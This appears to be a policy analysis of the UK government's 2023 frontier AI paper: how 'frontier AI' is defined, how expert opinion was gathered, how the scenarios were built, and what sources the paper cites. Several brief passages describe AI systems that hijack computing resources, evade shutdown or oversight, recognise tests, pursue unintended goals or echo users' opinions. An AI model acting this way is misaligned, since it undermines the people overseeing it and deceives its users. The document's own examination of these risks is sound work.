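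Models stay at the frontier for less time when the field moves faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests. It finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and that the acceleration began around April 2024. A model could be clearly at the frontier when it is released and no longer be there by the time outside researchers finish testing it.

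### Would a compute threshold do better?

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.

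Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a threshold of 10^26 operations in an appendix to the July 2023 white paper. They wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. A count of operations allows this because companies plan their compute carefully in advance, and it is also objective. Training at that scale would have cost roughly $100 million or more in compute at 2023 prices, so the rule would have spared universities and small firms. The British definition has none of these advantages. Nobody can be sure whether a model matches the best until it has been trained and tested.

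The drawback, which the white paper also pointed out, is that developers learn to get the same results with less compute. The main paper estimated that better algorithms were roughly halving the compute needed for a given result each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model from late 2023 with an eighth of the compute three years later, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be equally capable but well below California's threshold and only just above Europe's. The white paper suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to test scores, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. It also raised the concern that someone might take an openly released model just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed.

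The first problem had occurred in practice by the end of 2026. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the models under that threshold had advanced the frontier of capabilities, and many had used far fewer operations. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, as a LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Someone correctly replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

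Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California's definition. The law's broader duties apply to any developer with at least one model above the threshold, but developers must publish a report with a new release only if that model is itself above it. The British definition works better here because it includes any model that advances the frontier, however much compute it took to train.

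The European approach combines a capability test with a numerical threshold. The test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, which is nearly the British wording. The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. A company can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Using the number as a quick first check, backed by a test of capability, seems sensible.

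AI companies have begun to consider a third measure, pre-training loss, which scores how well a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss was an excellent research tool but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

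### Objections to the term, and the case for it

In July 2023, Infosecurity Magazine quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, calling frontier AI "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. He was right about the companies' definition. The government's definition includes models that "match" the most advanced ones, so it covers existing models, but which models count as frontier AI still changes over time.

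According to the magazine, other critics argued that AI companies had promoted the idea of a frontier to postpone regulation and shield the products they were already selling. The July wording would have had that effect if a legislature had copied it into law. That doesn't prove the companies intended it, and the white paper, several of whose authors worked at those companies, called for government intervention and said that today's risks needed urgent attention too.

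In her 2024 essay *The harms of terminology*, Gina Helfrich argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it evokes the history of colonial expansion, in which the frontier was land for the taking and the people already living there hardly counted. Her objection is to the word itself, so it would apply even if the government had defined the term perfectly. It's less clear how much the metaphor influences anyone's decisions. The main paper mostly uses the word as a label.

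A more practical complaint was that the term narrowed the agenda. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, listed election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy among the subjects that deserved attention. The government had already said that other international bodies and its own white paper on AI regulation would deal with such harms. But the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", as the law professor Lilian Edwards pointed out. Her point is a good one against the government's plans, but it has less force against the main paper, which covered several of these subjects anyway.

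The most awkward objection came from inside the government, when GO-Science wrote in Annex A that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks" at which it can match humans. GO-Science was objecting to a fixation on AGI, but the same argument applies equally to a definition that requires a wide variety of tasks. If risk doesn't depend on breadth, there is no obvious reason to leave out a narrow system that could help someone make a weapon.

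A defender of the definition could answer that breadth makes a model hard to predict. The builder of a narrow system for designing toxic molecules knows what harm it could do, but a general model may have abilities that its developers never looked for. Such surprises are most likely in the strongest models. This is the main argument of Anderljung and colleagues, and it is a decent reason to study those models separately, though it doesn't make them the only dangerous ones.

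Critics of the government's wording also overlooked an advantage of defining frontier AI by capability alone, which is that readers can test the main paper's claims about risk against evidence. If danger were part of the definition, the claim that frontier AI could pose severe risks would be true whatever the evidence showed.

Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, was one of the white paper's 24 authors, and he made a practical case for starting with frontier AI when he wrote about the American commitments. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he acknowledged that the July commitments left out GPT-4 and, apparently, narrow systems, and said that regulating narrow systems would also be important. But he thought it nearly impossible to get promises from everyone able to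 build a narrow system, whereas seven companies included most of those with the skills and computers to work at the frontier. A government that wants results from a two-day summit likewise has good reason to start with a small group.

That reasoning holds only while frontier models remain expensive. Anderljung and colleagues listed this among their main uncertainties, and said that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to focus on how people use them and on defending against misuse. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that more companies could reach the frontier than was assumed when the thresholds were set. They don't show that millions of people could, since even 10^25 operations is far beyond most organisations.

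## How did the Government Office for Science gather expert opinion?

GO-Science held workshops, took advice from individual experts, asked for comments on drafts and did its own reading of the literature. The resulting paper, the UK government's Annex A, is a good guide to what the experts disagreed about, but it gives little indication of how many held each view because GO-Science published no counts. About half of the people it named were computer scientists or engineers, and seven worked for the same company.

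The officials who worked on the scenarios are known, unlike the main paper's drafters. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), which is Annex C, names Jack Snape, Martin Glasspool and Tom Wells as the project's leaders and lists six colleagues. Annexes A and C draw on the same research, so some of these people probably worked on both.

Officials from 18 government bodies, including DSIT, also helped with Annex A. DSIT, which published the main paper, therefore had at least some contact with this research, but that doesn't show that the paper's drafters used it.

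GO-Science gave three totals for the experts it consulted. It thanked over 50 for Annex A, credited over 30 from industry and academia with helping to build the scenarios, and later gave a total of over 70 for both documents. These totals are compatible because the last one includes policymakers. The acknowledgements don't distinguish between people who gave advice, attended a workshop or commented on a draft, so it is unclear how much each person contributed. GO-Science also said that the contributors did not necessarily share the views in the annex.

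### Who was on the list?

The acknowledgements in the UK government's Annex A name 50 people. Fifteen of them had posts at AI or technology companies, including three who also worked at universities: Phil Blunsom (Oxford and Cohere), Samuel Bowman (New York University and Anthropic) and Zoubin Ghahramani (Cambridge and Google DeepMind). The 15 don't include people from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, or Digital Catapult, a publicly backed innovation centre.

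The shorter list in Annex C names 29 outside experts, all of whom also appear in Annex A.

| Company | Named in Annex A | Named in Annex C |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 7 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| IBM | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Cohere | 1 | 0 |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0 |
| Conjecture | 1 | 0 |
| All companies | 15 of 50 | 8 of 29 |

Google DeepMind had many contributors, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. OpenAI's only named contributor, Elizabeth Proehl, worked in its global affairs team. Google DeepMind probably featured so heavily because its headquarters are in London, which made it a natural company to consult. As a result, the government got mainly one frontier developer's views, although it wanted those of frontier developers in general.

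Meta is the most surprising absence, because GO-Science named it as one of four companies likely to develop frontier models in the near future and discussed its open source Llama models. Amazon and Apple, which GO-Science thought might soon join those four, are also missing, and so are the chip designer Nvidia and every Chinese developer. Some of these companies may still have helped, since GO-Science also thanked unnamed "industry stakeholders".

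Six people on the list come from the humanities and social sciences: two philosophers, an economist, a legal scholar, a political scientist and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society. The list also includes three medical researchers, all from Birmingham. Nobody on it is from a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation, and nobody's listed post is in international relations, although geopolitics was one of the main subjects of the scenarios. Officials from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence presumably covered some of that. The British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, also contributed as an institution. The only contributors with university posts outside Britain were Bowman, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Anton Korinek in Virginia.

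### How the scenarios were built

GO-Science wanted a small set of contrasting futures for 2030 that officials could test their policies against. It combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with several uncertain factors that are hard to quantify. The analyst lists the possible states of each factor, then discards combinations of states that are inconsistent with each other.

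According to the Government Office for Science, the team listed 27 uncertainties from its reading and the workshops. It then grouped them into five broad factors: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

The team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor. At the low end of capability, AI in 2030 would still work by "call and response", with a person overseeing it. At the high end, there would be an early form of AGI that could set its own goals, act without human input and improve itself. GO-Science acknowledged that using only two outcomes per factor was unrealistically simple, but this limited the number of combinations to 32 (2⁵).

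Next, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different factors for any that were implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors each have two possible outcomes. Thirteen combinations remained. GO-Science doesn't list the rejected pairs in its account of the method. If it eliminated combinations only in this way, it must have rejected at least four pairs, because rejecting three or fewer can't leave exactly 13.

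Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios, which helped GO-Science pick five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science doesn't report how many people voted or how they voted. Finally, the team wrote a story for each scenario, restoring the detail it had removed earlier, and scored each factor from 1 to 5. A high score for access, for example, means AI is widely available and not controlled by a few large companies.

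| Factor | Unpredictable advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI disrupts the workforce | Advanced AI on a knife edge | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open source developers combine AI systems into autonomous agents, some of which hijack computing resources to reach their goals. In "AI disrupts the workforce", narrow systems do what their operators expect but put people out of work. In the "Wild West", many moderately capable systems are in circulation, and the authorities can't cope with the resulting fraud. In the "knife edge" scenario, a company releases what it calls AGI, the evidence seems to support the claim, and nobody can test the system across all its possible uses. In "AI disappoints",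 progress is slow and investors lose interest.

This method makes people think about how the factors interact, which a list of separate risks doesn't. But the final set of scenarios has gaps. Both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with tightly controlled access score 4 or 5, so officials can't use the set to test a policy against a future in which open models are fairly safe. Annex C's list of outside experts also has nobody from Stability AI or Meta, the developers best placed to argue that such a future is possible. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, which the summit was meant to promote.

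GO-Science deliberately made the scenarios unfavourable. It left out any new action by the British government so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. It also left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to control the risks. This is reasonable for testing policies, but it means the five scenarios are not evidence that a good outcome is unlikely. GO-Science said explicitly that they were not predictions.

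### How GO-Science recorded disagreement

Contributors' estimates of when an initial AGI might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. In a note to Annex A, the UK government warned that this was not a large survey and that the sample was not meant to be representative. The warning matters because a range depends only on the most extreme answers. This one would be the same if nearly everyone had said 2035 and one person each had said 2025, 2070 and never. Contributors also disagreed about what AGI was, and it's unclear how likely it had to be by the date they gave, whereas the published surveys GO-Science cites asked about a 50% chance.

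GO-Science reported that "several" people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. Nine of the named contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, seven of them at Google DeepMind. Those several people may therefore have been colleagues who had discussed the question with each other for years. GO-Science warned readers about the commercial interests behind such forecasts.

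GO-Science described two broad views among experts of how AI might reach AGI. Some thought that more compute and data, with enough money, would keep producing breakthroughs using the existing type of model. Others thought this approach would reach its limits and further progress would need significant advances in the design of models and algorithms, and better hardware. Some were in between. GO-Science didn't say which view was more common, but it listed what would have to go wrong for the existing approach to falter: a shortage of compute, a plateau in the scaling laws, a shortage of good data, or disappointing demand. This list was more useful than a vote would have been, because officials could watch for each of the four problems.

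GO-Science sometimes gave the balance of opinion. Most of the experts it consulted expected that open source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories' models. They have been right so far, but the gap is small. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that open-weight models come out about three months after closed models of equivalent capability.

In other cases GO-Science set out a dispute and then argued that policymakers didn't need to settle it. Researchers disagreed, for example, about "emergent" abilities, which nobody designed and which appear only once a model is large enough. Some experts thought these abilities came from models following instructions and matching patterns in their training data. GO-Science argued that what mattered was whether an ability worked reliably, however it arose. This is mostly right, but the origin of an ability matters for regulation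 because, as GO-Science acknowledged later in the same annex, it is harder to prohibit an ability that emerges by surprise than one that somebody has to build.

The finding that attracted most attention was about existential risk, which GO-Science took to mean human extinction or the collapse of society. It concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned (pursuing its objectives in ways that people didn't intend), misused or poorly controlled. It added in the summary that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely".

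The summary's phrase "highly unlikely" could mislead readers, because it means a 10 to 20% chance on the probability scale at the end of Annex A, which is the same scale as in Annex B. The experts presumably meant something much lower. In the body of the annex, GO-Science wrote that many of them gave the risk a "very low likelihood" and saw few plausible routes to it, which sounds more like the scale's "remote chance" of 0 to 5%.

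The experts agreed rather more about which abilities would be most dangerous. They raised an AI system's ability to act autonomously, evade shutdown or human oversight, cooperate with other capable AI systems, recognise when it is being tested, and improve itself. They disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable shutdown mechanism.

### What contributors and the public said

When the government published its documents, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London who contributed to both annexes, told the Science Media Centre that they brought the literature together well. She considered human extinction far less likely than disruption to jobs. She wanted more academics from language technology and social science involved, because she thought the decisions were too important to leave to "big tech". She was talking about future work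 at least as much as about Annex A, but the make-up of GO-Science's list supports her point about social science.

Two contributors, Stilgoe and the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor, don't appear to have commented publicly on Annex A. Stilgoe had criticised the summit's agenda as too narrow. The Edinburgh Futures Institute, part of Vallor's university, published a blog post criticising the summit's narrowly technical framing. The post responds to announcements from early September 2023, so it was probably written before Annex A came out. It described frontier AI as systems not yet in use that might greatly surpass existing ones, while the government's later definition also covered models already in use. GO-Science largely agreed with the critics' main complaint, calling AI safety "a socio-technical challenge" that technical measures alone could not resolve.

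GO-Science acknowledged in Annex A that it had not done justice to some important considerations, and that more behavioural and social science, and more on public trust and energy use, would have helped. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who was not on the list, independently told the Science Media Centre that the lack of attention to environmental impact was "a huge oversight". GO-Science was right to list these gaps, but it could have filled some of them by inviting a few more people.

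The Government Office for Science also consulted the public. It says the research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, and each attended one workshop in person and another online. They ranked the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on development, then discussed the five scenarios and ranked the factors again. They agreed that safety was the most important factor. Their favourite scenario was "AI disappoints", because society and jobs still existed at the end of it.

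These results are weak evidence of what the public wants. Thirty-two people are too few to represent the country, and GO-Science conceded that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. GO-Science also chose the scenarios without participants' input, and the ones it chose emphasised problems. The facilitators told participants this, and participants had expressed more concern than excitement even before seeing the scenarios, so the scenarios don't fully explain their concern. But the facilitators also defined a safer system as one that is more reliable, better understood and appropriately used, which participants were unlikely to rank low.

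### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published new scenarios on 15 June 2026, working with DSIT and the AI Security Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. It kept the main features of the original method. There are still five scenarios for 2030, each built from scored factors and including no new UK policy, and GO-Science still declines to estimate how likely they are. It also repeats its advice not to focus too much on the AGI threshold.

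GO-Science's main change to the method was to add a sixth factor, the displacement of workers, which it had previously treated as part of how much people use AI. Separating them makes sense, because a firm can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. GO-Science also moved constraints such as shortages of compute from the access factor to capability, renamed "safety" as "security", and rewrote all the evidence.

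Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations. GO-Science says it used the same methodology as before, but its account of the update doesn't mention the elimination of combinations or the expert vote that it describes for the 2023 set. It describes revising the factors and rewriting the scenarios, with workshops and peer review. The new set therefore seems to be more a revision of the old one than a new selection from all the possible combinations.

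The new set fills some of the earlier gaps. GO-Science added a scenario called "Augmented growth" to give a more balanced picture. In it, AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them, and security and global cooperation both score 5. GO-Science also merged "Unpredictable advanced AI" into "Take-off", the successor to the "knife edge" scenario, and cut that scenario's safety score from 4 to 1. The old score was strange for a scenario in which a system might be able to get around its own safeguards. The new scores for "Slow burn", the successor to "AI disappoints", contain a small slip, with access scored 3 in the scenario's own description and 2 in the table comparing the old and new sets.

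GO-Science names 16 outside experts this time, five of whom also contributed to Annex A. Only Legg, of Google DeepMind, works for a frontier developer. The list again includes Korinek and adds the economists Diane Coyle and Sam Manning, which fits the new interest in jobs.

By 2026, the future that the experts in 2023 had treated as the slow extreme for 2030 was already out of date, so GO-Science had to raise the bottom of the capability scale in its update. A score of 1 for capability now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. In the original slow scenario, "AI disappoints", AI systems in 2030 still struggled with tasks of several steps and usually needed close supervision. GO-Science now cites estimates by METR, formerly ARC Evals, that the length of software tasks the best models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours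 in February 2026. AI does especially well at software, so this doesn't show equal progress at everything.

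## What kinds of literature does the main paper cite?

The main paper's mix of sources depends heavily on the subject. On biological and chemical weapons, the drafters cited research papers and a forthcoming report. On cyber-attacks, they relied mostly on journalists, security companies and government bodies. On loss of control, about half of their citations are to research papers, and many of the rest are to essays and magazine articles. They cited preprints somewhat more than other AI policy writers do, but that's easy to defend in such a young field. The bigger problem is that readers can rarely tell from a note what kind of source it cites.

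### What each chapter draws on

| Part of the main paper | Notes | Number of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and current capabilities | 1–68 | 68 |
| Future capabilities | 69–103 | 35 |
| Cross-cutting risk factors | 104–151 | 48 |
| Societal harms | 152–191 | 40 |
| Misuse | 192–247 | 56 |
| Loss of control | 248–279 | 32 |

Fourteen of the 279 notes only define a term, and seven others contain a comment or calculation but cite no source. The remaining 258 each cite at least one work, and often several.

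The paper relies on preprints and AI companies' own announcements for what models could do in late 2023. For how AI might improve, it uses research papers on scaling, data from Epoch AI and several personal blogs by people who try to forecast AI progress. Notes 68 and 69 both cite a blog post by the researcher Ajeya Cotra "and references therein", so readers have to find the underlying studies through the post. Note 100 is more helpful than most. In it, the UK government names three surveys of AI researchers, gives the number of respondents for each (406, 296 and 734), and warns that response rates of 17 to 20% may have biased the results.

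The technical part of the discussion of risk factors, on why models are unreliable and hard to understand, cites mostly research papers. The part on companies and markets draws on newspapers, for instance for the rivalry between Microsoft and Google, and on reports from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA had just reviewed the market for foundation models. Five notes cite its reports, and three of those give a section number.

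The paper's sources on societal harms vary by topic. For unreliable information, it cites mostly news stories and surveys by Ofcom, the communications regulator. For jobs, it cites academic economists and a Goldman Sachs report, and for bias, mostly academic work on machine learning.

### A count of three subjects

The table below counts every source in the notes on dual-use science (research that could also help someone make a weapon), cyber-attacks and loss of control. It counts a work once for each note that cites it, and leaves out notes that only define a term or add a comment. It groups research papers, including those by company staff, by whether the cited version had passed peer review, judging by the title and year. "Developer documents" are AI companies' own web pages and announcements. "Other" covers a book, a talk, testimony to the US Senate, a public statement and a web page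 of test results.

| Kind of source | Dual-use science (193–208) | Cyber (209–236) | Loss of control (248–279) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed work | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Preprints and working papers | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Developer documents | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Government and regulators | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Think tanks and charities | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| News and magazines | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Commercial blogs and reports | 0 | 6 | 1 |
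| Personal blogs and forum posts | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unpublished work | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total citations | 19 | 35 | 43 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The notes seldom name the journal, newspaper or website, so classifying a source often depends on recognising it. A technology executive's column in a business magazine, for example, counts here as news but could as easily count as commercial. Research papers make up 13 of the 19 citations on dual-use science, 21 of the 43 on loss of control and only 6 of the 35 on cyber-attacks, and reclassifying a few such items wouldn't change this overall pattern.

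### Cyber-attacks

Security companies often see new attacks before academics do, so it makes sense to cite them. The drafters cited Check Point on criminals who claimed in underground forums to be using ChatGPT to write malware. An academic study of those forums would have taken much longer to appear. But Check Point sells protection against malware, and so do the firms behind two other cited posts, on viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection. These companies have a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious. The drafters didn't mention this, and for most of these posts they gave only a title, surnames and a year, so a reader wouldn't know that a company was involved.

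Several of the many news stories only need to show that something happened, so their number is less worrying than it looks. A BBC report is a good source for a ransomware attack on a train company's ticket machines. It is weaker evidence for a general claim about what AI can do, and some of the cyber notes cite equally weak sources for general claims. One cites a blog post titled "How we cut the rate of GPT hallucinations from 20%+ to less than 2%".

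Nine of the 35 citations in this part of the paper are to sources that aren't about AI. These sources cover cyber-attacks and data breaches in general, except for a Citizens Advice report on "how post can enable domestic abuse", which is apparently about letters. That leaves at most 26 citations to literature on AI and cyber-attacks.

### Dual-use science and the unpublished report

The notes on dual-use science look the most academic of the three sets, with no news stories or blogs. But the 16 notes contain 19 citations to only ten different works. Three notes cite the same preprint on ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry software. Six cite the same report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and the drafters marked it "forthcoming" each time.

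The main paper cites that report for claims on both sides of the question. These include the disagreement among experts about how much AI adds to biological risk, the ability of models to give tailored scientific advice and help design experiments, and the "significant barriers" that novel laboratory work still presents. Readers could not check these claims against the report on the day the main paper came out. According to its website, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) released the report on 30 October 2023, five days after the main paper and two days before the summit. NTI's press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, announced the report in London "on the margins" of the summit.

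The published version is Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. According to a summary in the online catalogue *Open Access Free Library* (2023), its findings draw on interviews with more than 30 people who know about AI, biosecurity or related fields. Interviews are a good way to find out whether experts disagree, but testing a model is a better and more direct way to find out what it can do.

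The drafters had presumably seen a draft of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report, and citing it was better than using its findings without credit. A government can also have good reasons to use the latest work before it is public. But the drafters could have asked the Initiative to release the report a week earlier, or quoted the relevant passages in the notes. The web version of the main paper still lists the report as "forthcoming".

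Four other notes cite forthcoming work, on economic research, better algorithms, improvements to models after training, and the security of AI companies. The last, note 135, reads in full "Nevo & Lahav, forthcoming". Without a title, a reader in 2023 couldn't have searched for it. The work was probably an early version of a study RAND later published on protecting model weights from theft. RAND was one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's partners, so the drafters may have got it through that partnership.

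Note 192, which opens the chapter on misuse, cites only Annex B for the statement that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. Annex B contains much the same sentence and gives no evidence for it. The paper should have cited a better source for a claim of near certainty, or at least admitted that the evidence was secret.

### Loss of control

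In this chapter, the drafters cited research papers mainly for things that researchers had already observed, such as systems that pursued unintended goals in the laboratory and people who trusted algorithms too much. They cited arguments for how things might go wrong later, because nobody can observe a future in which people have lost control of AI. Note 262 cites "What Failure Looks Like", a forum post by Paul Christiano, who reviewed the paper, and a longer post by another researcher that builds on the same idea. Christiano's post describes a world in which people gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what anyone really wants.

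The drafters introduced these posts as descriptions of what such a process "might look like", which is fair, because an essay can describe a possibility clearly without proving it likely. Journals had also published little on the subject by 2023, and some of the best-known arguments had appeared only on forums. But note 262 gives no authors, dates or outlets, so a delegate who didn't know the field couldn't have told that these were forum posts.

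The drafters drew on an even narrower range of sources for the sceptics' case. In this chapter they cited only one, a magazine article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, which appears in two notes. The first note misspells Hanna's name, and the second omits it.

### Mistakes in the notes

Some of the mistakes are obvious from the notes themselves:

| Note | What the drafters wrote | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
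| 63 | "See also:" | Nothing follows it |
| 89 | Spending of $50m that triples every year for seven years would reach $150b | It would reach about $109b (50 million × 3⁷) |
| 91, 94, 115 | *Constitutional AI*, credited to Bai and others, to Anthropic, and to Kaplan and others | These are all the same paper |
| 152 | A paper by Solaiman and others, dated 2019 | It came out in June 2023 |
| 162, 257, 276 | A paper credited twice to Schiefer and others and once to Perez and others | This is also a single paper |
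| 224 | An article about ChatGPT, dated 2021 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as note 4 shows |

The paper in note 152 is *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). Irene Solaiman, another reviewer, was also lead author of a 2019 paper on the social impacts of language models. Note 239 cites the 2019 paper under a co-author's name. Perhaps someone mixed up the two.

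At least five more works appear under different lead authors or different years in different notes. WebGPT, a system that answers questions by searching the web, is credited to Nakano and others in note 62 and to Hilton and others in note 93. A few notes have full academic references with page numbers or publishers, while others have only a title. These inconsistencies suggest that several people compiled the notes separately and that nobody had time to merge them. The drafters were certainly still working close to publication. In note 98 they recorded visiting DeepMind's website on 27 September, and in note 120 they cited an Anthropic announcement from early October, less than three weeks before the paper came out.

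Most of these slips do little harm, because a reader can find the work from its title. The double credits matter more, because someone who skims the notes will see the same study credited to Schiefer in one place and Perez in another, and may think that two teams independently found that models repeat their users' opinions back to them. The wrong date in note 152 could lead a reader to dismiss a current paper as outdated.

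A longer schedule and a larger staff make such errors easier to catch. In the acknowledgements to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank a named person for quality control and formatting of the citations. The main paper's acknowledgements mention only the eight reviewers.

### Is it a problem to cite so many preprints?

The usual defence of citing preprints is that a fast-moving field can't wait for journals. *The Robots are Here* (2023), a review of language models in computing education, came out in October 2023, the same month as the main paper. It included preprints from arXiv, the main preprint server for computing, and explained that leaving them out would have lost up to a year of results from a period of less than three years. Some of the people who read papers for the review had doubts about their quality, but the review kept those papers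 because they met its criteria.

The defence is even stronger for the main paper. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) reports that peer review can take between six months and two years. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only seven months before the government published its paper, so there could have been hardly any peer-reviewed research on the leading model. A paper on frontier AI that cited only journal articles would mostly have described older systems.

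The drafters' reliance on preprints wasn't unusual either. In the three subjects counted above, 24 of the 40 citations to research papers (60%) are to preprints or working papers. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on AI rules that companies, universities, charities and others had sent to US agencies, and found that 41.9% of the research citations were to preprints. They classified each paper by its status on the day the comment was submitted. By that method, at least four of the 24 citations here would count as peer-reviewed, because journals or conferences had accepted those papers by October 2023, and the share would fall to about half. That is still a bit higher than in the American comments, but 40 citations on three subjects are too small a sample for the difference to mean much.

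Citing preprints was also common among academics. Suh and colleagues looked at papers about AI and policy in a large index of academic publications. In 2023, about half of those from the United States and two fifths of those from Europe cited at least one arXiv preprint. This is a looser measure than the share of citations that are to preprints.

Many preprints also pass peer review eventually. Tran and colleagues found that 401 of the 921 different preprints in the comments they studied, or 43.5%, had done so, and the newest had had little time. Some of the preprints the main paper cites, including ChemCrow, later appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Preprints therefore deserve considerably more trust than blog posts. Later publication doesn't establish that the early versions were right, though, since reviewers may ask for changes before they accept a paper, and they sometimes miss errors.

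Preprints can be easier to check than journal articles, because they are free and normally describe their methods in full, whereas a journal article may be behind a paywall. But checking them takes expertise. A machine learning researcher can judge whether an experiment was any good, but the main paper was for ministers and officials, most of whom could not. Peer review gives these readers some assurance that a specialist has looked at the work, and without it they depend on the drafters' judgement.

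The drafters could therefore have helped readers a good deal just by labelling their sources. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, does this. It ranks sources in four tiers and gives the tier wherever it affects how strong a claim is. It uses peer-reviewed work as its main evidence and treats preprints as provisional. Industry reports come with a warning about conflicts of interest, and blogs and vendors' documents count only as evidence of what practitioners are discussing. The main paper cites an article in *Nature*, a company's blog and a report not yet published in the same way, with a superscript number.

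How a paper uses its sources also matters. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), a review of research on the harms of these models, found many preprints in its search results. It used them only to show the range of concerns raised, and warned readers to interpret the findings with caution. The main paper often uses its sources in the same way, for instance when it lists possible harms from false information. But it also relies on preprints for findings about what models can do, and a similar warning would have been useful there.

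### How Annex A compares

GO-Science told readers of Annex A that it relied on preprints, but the main paper has no such notice. The annex's 189 references also follow a more consistent format that usually names the outlet, so readers can see that one survey of trustworthy AI is on arXiv and another is in *ACM Computing Surveys*, a peer-reviewed journal.

The difference lies in how GO-Science wrote about its sources, which aren't obviously better. The last nine references, on autonomous agents and trustworthy AI, are four product or company websites, three preprints, one page from the Alan Turing Institute and one journal article. In Annex A, GO-Science reports a claim that AutoGPT had built an app by itself, but adds that the claim comes from "an unverified blog" and cites another company's post about how often the program gets stuck. It also advises caution about early findings that AI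 makes skilled workers more productive until someone has replicated them, and notes that the most extensive tests of models tend to come from their developers, with limited peer review.

The main paper's only source on AutoGPT is the program's own website. The drafters also wrote, correctly but without citing a source, that AI agents of the time often got stuck in loops.

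## What information came from AI developers?

Much of the main paper's evidence about what models could do came from AI developers, but almost all of it was already public. The drafters took it from company research papers, product announcements and interviews with chief executives. Company staff also advised GO-Science on Annex A. In June 2023 three companies promised the government early access to their models, but nothing in the main paper appears to come from such access. The Frontier AI Taskforce was still trying to secure that access five days after the paper came out.

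### Company papers and announcements

In the main paper, the UK government lists twelve things that frontier AI could do, with varying reliability. The notes show who produced the evidence for each.

| Ability | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|
| Converse fluently | No source given |
| Write working code | OpenAI, Microsoft and outside researchers |
| Score highly in exams | OpenAI |
| Generate plausible news articles | OpenAI |
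| Combine ideas from different fields | Microsoft and Google |
| Explain new jokes | Google |
| Translate | Outside researchers |
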